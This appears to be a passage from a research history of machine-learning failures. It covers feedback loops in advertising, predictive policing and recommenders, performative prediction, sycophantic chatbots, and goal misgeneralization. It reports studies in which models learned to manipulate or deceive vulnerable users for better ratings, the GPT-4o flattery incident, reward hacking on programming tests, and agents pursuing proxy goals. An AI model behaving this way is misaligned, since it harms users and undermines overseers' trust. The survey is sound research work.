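Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the error as nearly quadratic. The error was still far closer to the lower limit than to the upper one, since a 61% excess is about 1.6 times the minimum and the upper limit was several hundred times the minimum. They also acknowledge a 2019 study by Tianxing He and colleagues, which found that language models can recover from bad beginnings on their own. Attempts to fix the problem had brought modest gains. In *An Empirical Comparison on Imitation Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Paraphrase Generation*, Du and Ji (2019) used scheduled sampling, which they regard as a form of DAgger, to train a program that rewords sentences. Its average score rose from 56.1 to 58.0 on Quora questions and from 46.9 to 47.4 on Twitter posts.

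The theory of DAgger suggests why a single error does less harm in text than on a racetrack. A sentence with one odd word usually still has many sensible continuations, so *u* is small, whereas a kart that has left the track has none.

### Models that misread their own actions

In the speech experiment, neighbouring slices usually had the same label, so the network had learned to rely on the previous label and neglect the sound. Pomerleau had guarded against a similar problem in 1989. ALVINN's network received a signal showing whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and had to output the same information for the current image. Since the answer rarely changed, the network could have learned to copy the signal and ignore the current image, so Pomerleau made the signal random early in training.

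Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave this problem a general name in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They imagine a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program that learns from recordings of the driver can predict braking very well from the light, even though the light is an effect of braking, and so may ignore the pedestrian in the road. When the program drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no cue to brake. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. The extra information improved predictions of the expert's moves but made the programs play worse. As a remedy, they trained a policy that could use different subsets of the inputs, then found the right subset by testing the policy in the game or by consulting the expert.

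Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described a subtler confusion in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). Suppose an expert knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert's choices doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say the left one. In the records, the prize was always in the box the expert chose, so the model continues as if the prize were on the left, although the chance is still one half. The paper calls such mistakes delusions. To avoid them, a model has to treat its own actions as interventions, which reveal nothing about hidden facts, and learn only from what happens afterwards. A language model that invents a date and then builds an argument on it may be making the same mistake, because the writers in its training data often had reasons for the dates they gave.

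### Long tasks and training on a model's own outputs

Language models that work as agents may take hundreds of steps, so small error rates matter again. If every step must succeed and each independently has a 99% chance of success, an agent has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing 693 steps. Akshit Sinha and colleagues made this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and tested whether the steps are independent. They gave models a simple repetitive task together with the plan for doing it, and planted errors in the record of earlier steps. Models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when the record contained more errors. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this effect.

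Developers now often train models on text the models have written themselves. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab describe a method, inspired in part by DAgger, in which a small model writes an answer and a stronger one grades every token. The stronger model serves as the expert that was missing in 2015, since it can judge what should come next after any beginning, including a bad one.

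Reinforcement learning also trains a model in situations that its own actions create. It relies on a reward instead of imitating a stronger model, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

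## Feedback loops in recommender systems, predictive policing and chatbots

A system that interacts with people can create a feedback loop by changing what they do, and even what they want, and then training on their responses. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, it sends drivers there and their cars slow the traffic. The next day, the app learns from that slower traffic.

Several research communities had studied part of such a feedback loop while treating the rest as constant. Recommender systems choose which films, articles or products to show people, and their developers usually scored predictions on logs of past behaviour. Reinforcement learning researchers studied actions that change the world, but seldom studied settings where people's preferences change. Researchers in human-computer interaction studied how people respond to software, but usually did not train the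 software. Few ordinary experiments contained the whole loop, so all three groups could have missed the failure.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had faced a version of the problem in the 1970s, when governments used statistical models fitted to past economic data to predict the effects of new policies. In a 1976 paper, Robert Lucas of the University of Chicago objected that people's past behaviour depended partly on the policies they had expected. Past data might show, for example, that unemployment falls when inflation rises. But if a government permanently raises inflation to create jobs, firms and workers will come to expect it and adjust wages and prices, and the pattern will disappear.

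This argument, the Lucas critique, is closely related to Goodhart's law, which was published a year earlier. Lucas wanted economists to model how people make decisions, assuming that their underlying tastes stay the same when the policy changes, but a recommender system may change those tastes too.

### Advertisements at Bing

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) described three feedback loops in the software that placed ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The software estimated the probability that a user would click on each ad, multiplied this by the advertiser's bid, and used the result to choose and position the ads. Users who saw too many irrelevant ads learned to ignore them or went to another search engine. Advertisers changed their bids according to their returns. The clicks also became training data for the next model, so each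 model influenced what its successor could learn.

Data from such a system can be very misleading. Bottou and colleagues used two groups of 2,000 pages to examine whether a strong ad at the top helps or harms the ad below it. The table gives the share of pages on which users clicked the second ad.

| Estimated chance of a click on the top ad | All pages | Pages with a low estimate for the second ad | Pages with a high estimate for the second ad |
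|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

A strong top ad seems to help the second ad when all pages are counted together, but seems to hurt it within each of the last two columns. This is probably because people who want to buy something click more on every ad, and the software, which uses their search terms, gives all the ads higher estimates. Bottou and colleagues warned that another hidden factor could reverse the conclusion again.

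They therefore made random changes to the live system. An ad needed a minimum score to appear in the prominent positions, and for each page the software multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. The team collected 22 million pages over five weeks. They could then estimate the effect of a different setting by importance weighting, which counts a page more heavily if its multiplier would be more common under that setting. Bottou and colleagues cite Shimodaira's paper on covariate shift. Their estimates for a minimum about 18% lower closely matched a second live test. OpenAI's simulation of a model's release, which replays recorded conversations, is similarly a way to estimate what a different system would have done.

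Most of these estimates left out two of the three loops because they assumed that neither users nor advertisers would react. Bottou and colleagues stated this assumption and wanted it kept "under constant scrutiny". Near the end of the paper, they dropped it for advertisers and calculated how each would adjust its bid after a small change in the system. They proposed the same analysis for users but did not carry it out.

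### Police patrols

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where officers should patrol. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated one product, PredPol, on drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained why this happens using an urn of coloured balls, a model long used in probability theory.

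An urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day a police chief draws one ball at random, sends the only patrol officer to that district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the chief adds another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours in the urn represents the chief's current belief about where crime happens.

Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to match crime, which would mean sending 11/21 of them, or about 52%, to B. If the urn contains *n*_A red and *n*_B black balls, the probability that the next added ball is black is

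0.11 *n*_B / (0.10 *n*_A + 0.11 *n*_B).

When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, the next ball added has a 52% chance of being black, which is the right share. When 60% of the balls are black, the chance is 62%, so the black share tends to keep growing, and in the long run district B gets every patrol. If the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, the final division of patrols depends on luck and on the balls the urn started with. If it started with one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely.

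Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's data. The two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Estimates of drug use implied that the first district should get 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them.

Their remedy is to ignore some of the crimes that officers find. If 90% of patrols go to A, the remedy discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. District A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 of its crime rate to the records and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9 of its own, so the effect of the patrols cancels out. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is a variant of a method Horvitz and Thompson published for sample surveys in 1952. This correction changes only the software's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the program. In a simulation of PredPol, the corrected predictions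 varied around the right division.

The extreme result depends on the assumption that a crime enters the records only if an officer finds it, but residents also report crimes. If reports count as much as officers' discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts district B's eventual share in the 10% and 11% example at about 54%, close to the correct 52%. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and there is considerable evidence that they do not. PredPol's own method also seemed to remain vulnerable in the simulations even with many reports.

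### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, two computer scientists and a sociologist, simulated the feedback loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). They gave 100 simulated users fixed preferences, added ten new items each round, and had each user choose one item per round. Users were more likely to choose items near the top of their recommendations. They compared six recommenders, including one based on popularity, one based on friends' choices, a random one, and an ideal one that ranked items by how much each user would actually enjoy them.

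To measure how alike two users had become, the researchers divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who have each seen ten films, five of them the same, score 5/15, or one third. The researchers then subtracted the score the same pair would have had with ideal recommendations.

When a recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have with an ideal recommender, but the effect faded. When recommenders were retrained after every round, all but the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the similarity kept growing without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. The excess similarity was generally largest among users who enjoyed their choices less than they would have with ideal recommendations.

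A test on held-out data from the same website would not reveal this, because the old recommender has already influenced those data. Such a test also favours new systems that resemble the old one. Chaney and colleagues mention MovieLens, a site that recommends films by comparing users' ratings. Many researchers use its records as a benchmark, and methods that also compare users' ratings will probably score well on them. Chaney and colleagues attribute the field's interest in predicting ratings partly to the Netflix contest, one of Donoho's examples of the common task framework.

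### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem and developed a theory of it. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

Suppose a model predicts a single number, and the average outcome is 1 plus half the prediction. If the model first predicts 0, the average outcome is 1, so retraining moves the prediction to 1. The average outcome then becomes 1.5, and further retraining moves the prediction to 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. At 2, the average outcome equals the prediction, and retraining no longer changes the prediction.

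In general, let *D*(θ) be the distribution of cases that results from using model θ, and let ℓ(*Z*; θ) be the model's error on a case *Z*. A model θ_S is stable if no other model would do better on the data that θ_S produces:

θ_S minimizes E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)] over θ, with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ_S).

A model θ_O is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce:

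θ_O minimizes E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)] over θ, with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

In the example above, the stable and optimal predictions are both 2, provided that the random variation around the average is always the same. They differ if the prediction also affects how uncertain the outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. They also give the example of a bank that charges customers more interest if it expects them to default, which makes default more likely. Suppose the share of a risky group that defaults is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 75% is stable, because exactly 75% then default. But the optimal prediction is about 83%, which leads nearly 77% to default. Although this prediction is too high, its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the outcome is less uncertain when more customers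 default.

Retraining does not always reach a stable model. In the first example, each retraining halves the prediction's distance from 2. If the average outcome were instead 1 plus one and a half times the prediction, the predictions would be 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and would keep growing without limit. In other cases the predictions alternate, as when drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy and crowd onto it when the app predicts it will be clear. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the error function is suitably smooth and curved and the data respond weakly enough to a change in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together.

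Data miners had been retraining models for decades to deal with concept drift, but had usually treated the drift as something the model did not cause. Perdomo and colleagues took a published table of applications with concept drift and marked those where the model could be causing it, including fraud detection and recommendation. They also showed that games like the one between a spammer and a spam filter are a special case of their theory.

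Others have since extended the theory. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that stable models can be far from optimal and developed ways to search for the optimal one directly. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists several refinements of retraining, such as limiting how much a model may change each time. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) adapts the theory to statistical estimates with confidence intervals.

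### Systems with a reason to change people

A bank that looked for the optimal model would gain by pushing customers into default. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning program will exploit this kind of opportunity. In reinforcement learning, a program is normally meant to change its future inputs, as when a robot walks to a door and changes what its camera sees. A program that predicts which articles people will click is supposed to learn their interests, but it could also score well by making those interests easier to predict.

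Krueger and colleagues built a small test for this. A program has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training did not produce this trick, because it adjusts the program only to reduce the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to use the trick scored better and multiplied, as organisms that played dead had in Ofria's experiment.

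They found a similar effect in a simulated news service. Seeing an article at the top of the page made users more interested in that type of article, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed more and faster. The extra change appeared only in programs that were right more than 60% of the time. Nobody had changed the stated objective, and a designer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement. They also tried moving programs between copies of their environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the news service.

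Krueger and colleagues built the changes in users' interests into their simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes a way to estimate such changes before a recommender goes into use. The method compares them with "safe shifts", for instance by checking the recommendations against users' original preferences or the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. In simulations, recommenders that were penalized for departing from these standards stayed much closer to them. Carroll and colleagues hoped to apply the method to real users, but it depends on a model of how people choose, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

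### What each field held fixed

Much of this work fits the idea that each field held part of the feedback loop fixed. Ensign and colleagues kept crime rates constant, although patrols may deter crime, and Chaney and colleagues kept user preferences constant. Reinforcement learning offered a way to describe systems that affect their surroundings, but Chaney and colleagues note that in recommendation the reward was usually clicks or revenue.

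But Bottou and colleagues had already described the whole loop in 2012. Chaney and colleagues cite their paper, and Perdomo and colleagues cite both it and the policing study. Perdomo and colleagues were probably right that supervised learning had neglected the problem, since predictions had influenced outcomes in lending and advertising for years before there was a theory of retraining. Krueger and colleagues use the asthma patients in Caruana's pneumonia data as an example, but they cite none of these papers. Perdomo and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* had appeared only seven months before their paper.

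The papers by Bottou, Ensign, Perdomo and Krueger and their respective colleagues also do not cite Lucas. In Bottou's case, the omission is weak evidence of a lack of contact with economics, because the paper draws heavily on economists who study auctions, and its analysis of how advertisers react addresses the same difficulty Lucas raised. Perdomo and colleagues cite sociologists who had studied how economic theories change markets.

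Researchers' access to live systems probably mattered at least as much as what they read. Microsoft could change advertisements at random on millions of pages, while most academic researchers had only logs or simulated users.

### Sycophancy

A chatbot is sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear instead of what is true or in their interests. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back. A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training on such preferences can therefore encourage sycophancy even if users never change.

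Developers were also becoming interested in learning directly from users' ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so the manipulation could easily go unnoticed in an average over all users. Carroll had led the work on recommenders two years earlier, so the concern that systems might change their users reached chatbot research partly through a researcher who worked on both.

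In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's published rules for its models, which have a section against sycophancy.

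OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings probably made the problem worse. The company published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

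The tests before release also failed to stop it. Standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, but their approval was weak evidence that the model was not flattering them. Safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The company had discussed sycophancy for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the groups in charge of releases had not yet made that research part of their process.

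OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when users rated the model well. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Later experiments suggest how sycophancy could become a feedback loop. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were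 more willing to use it again. A developer who judged models by ratings or return visits would therefore tend to choose the sycophantic one.

The evidence on longer use is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

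## Goal misgeneralization, between reinforcement learning and supervised learning

Reinforcement learning researchers usually tested an agent in the same game or simulator where it had trained. Such a test cannot reveal goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting because that goal and the right one had looked the same in training. Researchers in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers, did test on new data. But their programs sorted pictures or sentences, so nobody had much reason to ask what goals they were pursuing. Of the failures in this history, goal misgeneralization is the best candidate for one of Campbell's gaps.

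### Testing agents where they trained

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) explains why few people worried about overfitting to data in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, researchers have a fixed dataset and must hold some of it back for testing. Reinforcement learning researchers can run a simulator for as long as necessary and get fresh data every time. The paper therefore describes overfitting to data as "typically not a concern in reinforcement learning".

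They worried instead about researchers tuning a learning method until it suits one benchmark and little else. In the extreme case, someone could enter a program that already contains the best policy for a familiar test problem and beat every program that has to learn it. They proposed evaluating each method on many variants of a problem, such as hovering a helicopter in different unknown winds. But the agent would keep learning in each variant, so this would measure how well the method learns, not whether a finished policy works somewhere new.

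A year later, in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned dozens of old Atari video games into what became a standard benchmark. They knew not to train and test on the same data, and applied this rule to whole games, tuning their methods on five and evaluating them on fifty others. But on each of those fifty, the agent played 5,000 training rounds and then 500 evaluation rounds of the same game. *ToyBox* (2018) describes the same practice among Atari researchers.

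Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what this habit had hidden. They built CoinRun, a game whose levels a computer generates. The player starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and there are obstacles and enemies in between. The only reward is for reaching the coin. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new ones from the same generator. The better of their two basic network designs succeeded at these rates:

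| Number of training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

Standard supervised learning remedies for overfitting also improved the agents' results on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning researchers had seldom used them because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by some of the same researchers, introduced a larger set of generated games called Procgen and reported heavy overfitting in most of them.

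New CoinRun levels had different obstacles, but the coin was still at the far right of every level, so an agent that had learned to run right would score the same as one that had learned to reach the coin. Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder version with coins scattered at random, where running right would not have been enough, but they used it only to measure overfitting again.

### Moving the coin

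Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them on levels with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in a larger share reduced it further.

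The researchers found similar behaviour in three other games. A simulated mouse, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

In the last game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the round trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

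The exact goal the CoinRun agent had learned is harder to identify, because running right, reaching the end and touching the final wall usually coincide. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. These agents also have a second component, called a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to it. The critic had thus learned a different proxy from the component that chooses the agent's actions.

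### Why a single score hides the failure

In CoinRun, an agent scores zero whether it dies at the first obstacle or skilfully passes every obstacle and runs past the coin. To tell these failures apart, a researcher has to guess what else the agent might be pursuing and measure that too. Langosco and colleagues separately counted how often agents died or got stuck and how often they reached the end without the coin.

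They also proposed a formal test that compares two explanations for the path τ that an agent takes:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *P*(*R*) *p*(τ | *R*) and *p*_device(τ) = Σ *P*(*d*) *p*(τ | *d*).

The first sum gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward function *R*, and the second gives its probability if the agent is following some rule *d* with no particular goal. *P* is the prior probability of each *R* or *d*. If the agent earns little of the intended reward but *p*_agent is larger on average, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. On a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was above 0.99 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.07 for a path that got stuck after the starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

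The distinction matters because an agent that stays competent can do worse than one that doesn't. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, it could follow an expert that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved little. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot. It kept collecting penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received.

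In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) draw a more general conclusion about an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions normally help the agent, but they can make it more efficient at reaching the wrong result if the ratings are wrong. A technique that reduces ordinary failures may therefore increase goal misgeneralization.

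### Examples outside reinforcement learning

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that would apply to any learning system. They count a model as capable of a task in a new setting if a little further tuning would make it do the task well there. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The definition does not require the model to represent that goal or to want anything.

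In one of their examples, they gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of two unknown letters, then evaluates an expression containing them. Gopher then did well with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

Their simplest example needs no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights that explain the past choices of a customer, Alice. Alice scores a flight by subtracting 1 for each unit of cost, 5 for a stop and 3 for flying at night. The assistant instead settles on weights that add 1 for each unit of cost, subtract 5 for a stop and add 2 for flying at night.

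| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both prefer the non-stop flight, so the assistant predicts Alice's choice correctly. If it then has to choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 8, it scores them 4 and 10 and books the one Alice would hate.

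InstructGPT is a less certain example of goal misgeneralization. This early OpenAI model, trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen mostly innocuous questions in training, where an informative answer was always good. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too. If so, the feedback was wrong, and this was not goal misgeneralization.

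### How rare the revealing cases can be

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when training can leave the wrong goal in place. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal has an expected true reward more than a chosen amount *C* below the best possible. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to a larger share β in deployment.

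Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese, which is in the corner on 99% of training levels but only 10% of levels in deployment. A mouse that always finds the cheese averages 1 in both settings. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never comes across the cheese on its way, averages 0.99 in training and 0.10 in deployment. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it can stop anywhere within some tolerance of the best average, say 0.02, it may produce the mouse that goes to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, here 1%, is no larger than the tolerance, but they did not prove how likely it is.

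They recommend training on regret, the gap between a policy's result on a level and the best possible result there:

*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the levels that give the agent the most regret, and the agent learns to keep even this worst case small. The mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of only 0.01 on the training levels. The adversary would show it nothing but levels with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is 1. If the agent can see the whole level, a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best result in use, however the mix of levels changes.

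Real training methods only approximate this. In experiments with three small maze games, ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. They were less reliable in the game with keys and chests. The adversary normally has to estimate the best possible result from the best one seen so far, and agents in that game seldom did well by luck. One regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. These methods also need some way to reach distinguishing levels and a correct reward on those levels.

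When several goals fit the training data, the data alone don't determine which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They let each agent choose between pairs of objects, including unfamiliar ones, and scored each object based on the agent's choices. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the scoring, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained directly. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco's agent had favoured colour, preferring the yellow gem to the line.

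### Where the idea came from

Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the problem to online writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano in 2016. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) was the longest early treatment. It was supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper considers what would happen if training produced a "mesa-optimizer", a program that itself searches for good plans. Training would select the program by one objective, but the program would choose its plans by another, which nobody had written down.

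"Risks from Learned Optimization" drew an analogy to evolution, which selected human beings for passing on their genes but produced people who care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children. The paper used "outer alignment" for matching the training objective to the designers' intentions, and "inner alignment" for matching the trained program's own objective to the training objective. In a hypothetical example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might still navigate well but go to other red objects instead, so its "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

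Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, separated the two kinds of failure in a forum note, *2-D Robustness* (2019). Matthew Barnett proposed the game with keys and chests on a forum that year, and Evan Hubinger suggested the cheese maze in 2020. Langosco's team, most of whom met through the AI Safety Camp programme, built both environments. They first called the problem "objective robustness failure", then adopted Rohin Shah's term, "goal misgeneralization".

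People in these discussions were worried about very capable future systems, so they had little interest in an agent that merely breaks down. They could also publish an argument without an experiment or a benchmark score. In an undated forum post, *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Richard Ngo suggests another reason, which is that machine learning researchers thought of a goal as something people specify through a reward function. That left little room for asking what goal an agent had acquired.

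Reinforcement learning already had some related ideas. Satinder Singh and colleagues made the comparison with evolution in 2010, and noted that an agent with limited ability may earn more true reward by training on a proxy. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour knew that several reward functions can explain the same actions. But according to Langosco and colleagues, no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization.

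Technical limits also help explain the timing. An agent can show this failure only if its skills carry over to new settings, and Cobbe and colleagues reported that agents that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed completely on the eleventh. Before researchers trained agents on thousands of generated levels, most agents would probably have died in a new level before reaching any goal, right or wrong. The demonstration came less than four years after CoinRun appeared. But a simpler program, like the flight assistant, could have shown the problem decades earlier if anyone had thought it was worth publishing.

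### The dispute over the term

Goal misgeneralization could also be described as distribution shift, or as shortcut learning by an agent. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues agree that it is a special case of failure to generalize, and both teams cite the work on image classifiers. But they argue that an agent coherently pursuing a wrong goal can do more harm than a confused one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the shortcut is in the reward function an agent seems to follow, and not just in its policy. That distinction matters for the CoinRun agent, which overcame unfamiliar obstacles to get to the wrong place.

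The reply is weaker for classifiers. Shah and colleagues count Zech's X-ray network as an example of goal misgeneralization and describe its goal as detecting the hospital, but this adds little to saying that the network used a shortcut. If such cases count, medical and vision researchers had already recorded part of the failure, and the gap between fields was narrower than it seems. More varied training data, the main remedy that both teams tested, is also what researchers who study distribution shift would suggest.

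Ngo objects from the other direction in his post, where he regrets that AI safety researchers adapted their ideas to suit machine learning and gives "goal misgeneralization" as an example. "Misgeneralization" implies that there is a correct way to generalize, but he thinks the underlying problem is that correct generalization is not well defined. He now thinks less of his own 2022 paper because it tried to adapt ideas in the same way. Another forum post, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, similarly denies that the main obstacle is a model's confusion about what its supervisors want.

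The yellow gem supports Ngo's point. Nobody had said whether colour or shape should count, and Langosco and colleagues call the choice a failure only if the designer meant the agent to seek lines. In the coin example, by contrast, the reward function is unambiguous wherever the coin lies. The translation was also useful because it led to repeatable experiments and a definition precise enough for theorems. Ngo grants that machine learning researchers are good at making ideas more precise.

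### Evidence in language models

Language models learn from both examples and rewards, and they increasingly work as agents. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Anthropic's 2025 experiment with cheating on programming tests is an example. The reward in that experiment was faulty because it rewarded cheating, so only the wider, unrewarded misbehaviour resembles goal misgeneralization. It is also unclear whether a single wrong goal would explain all of that misbehaviour, in the way that the goal of running right explains the CoinRun agent's behaviour.

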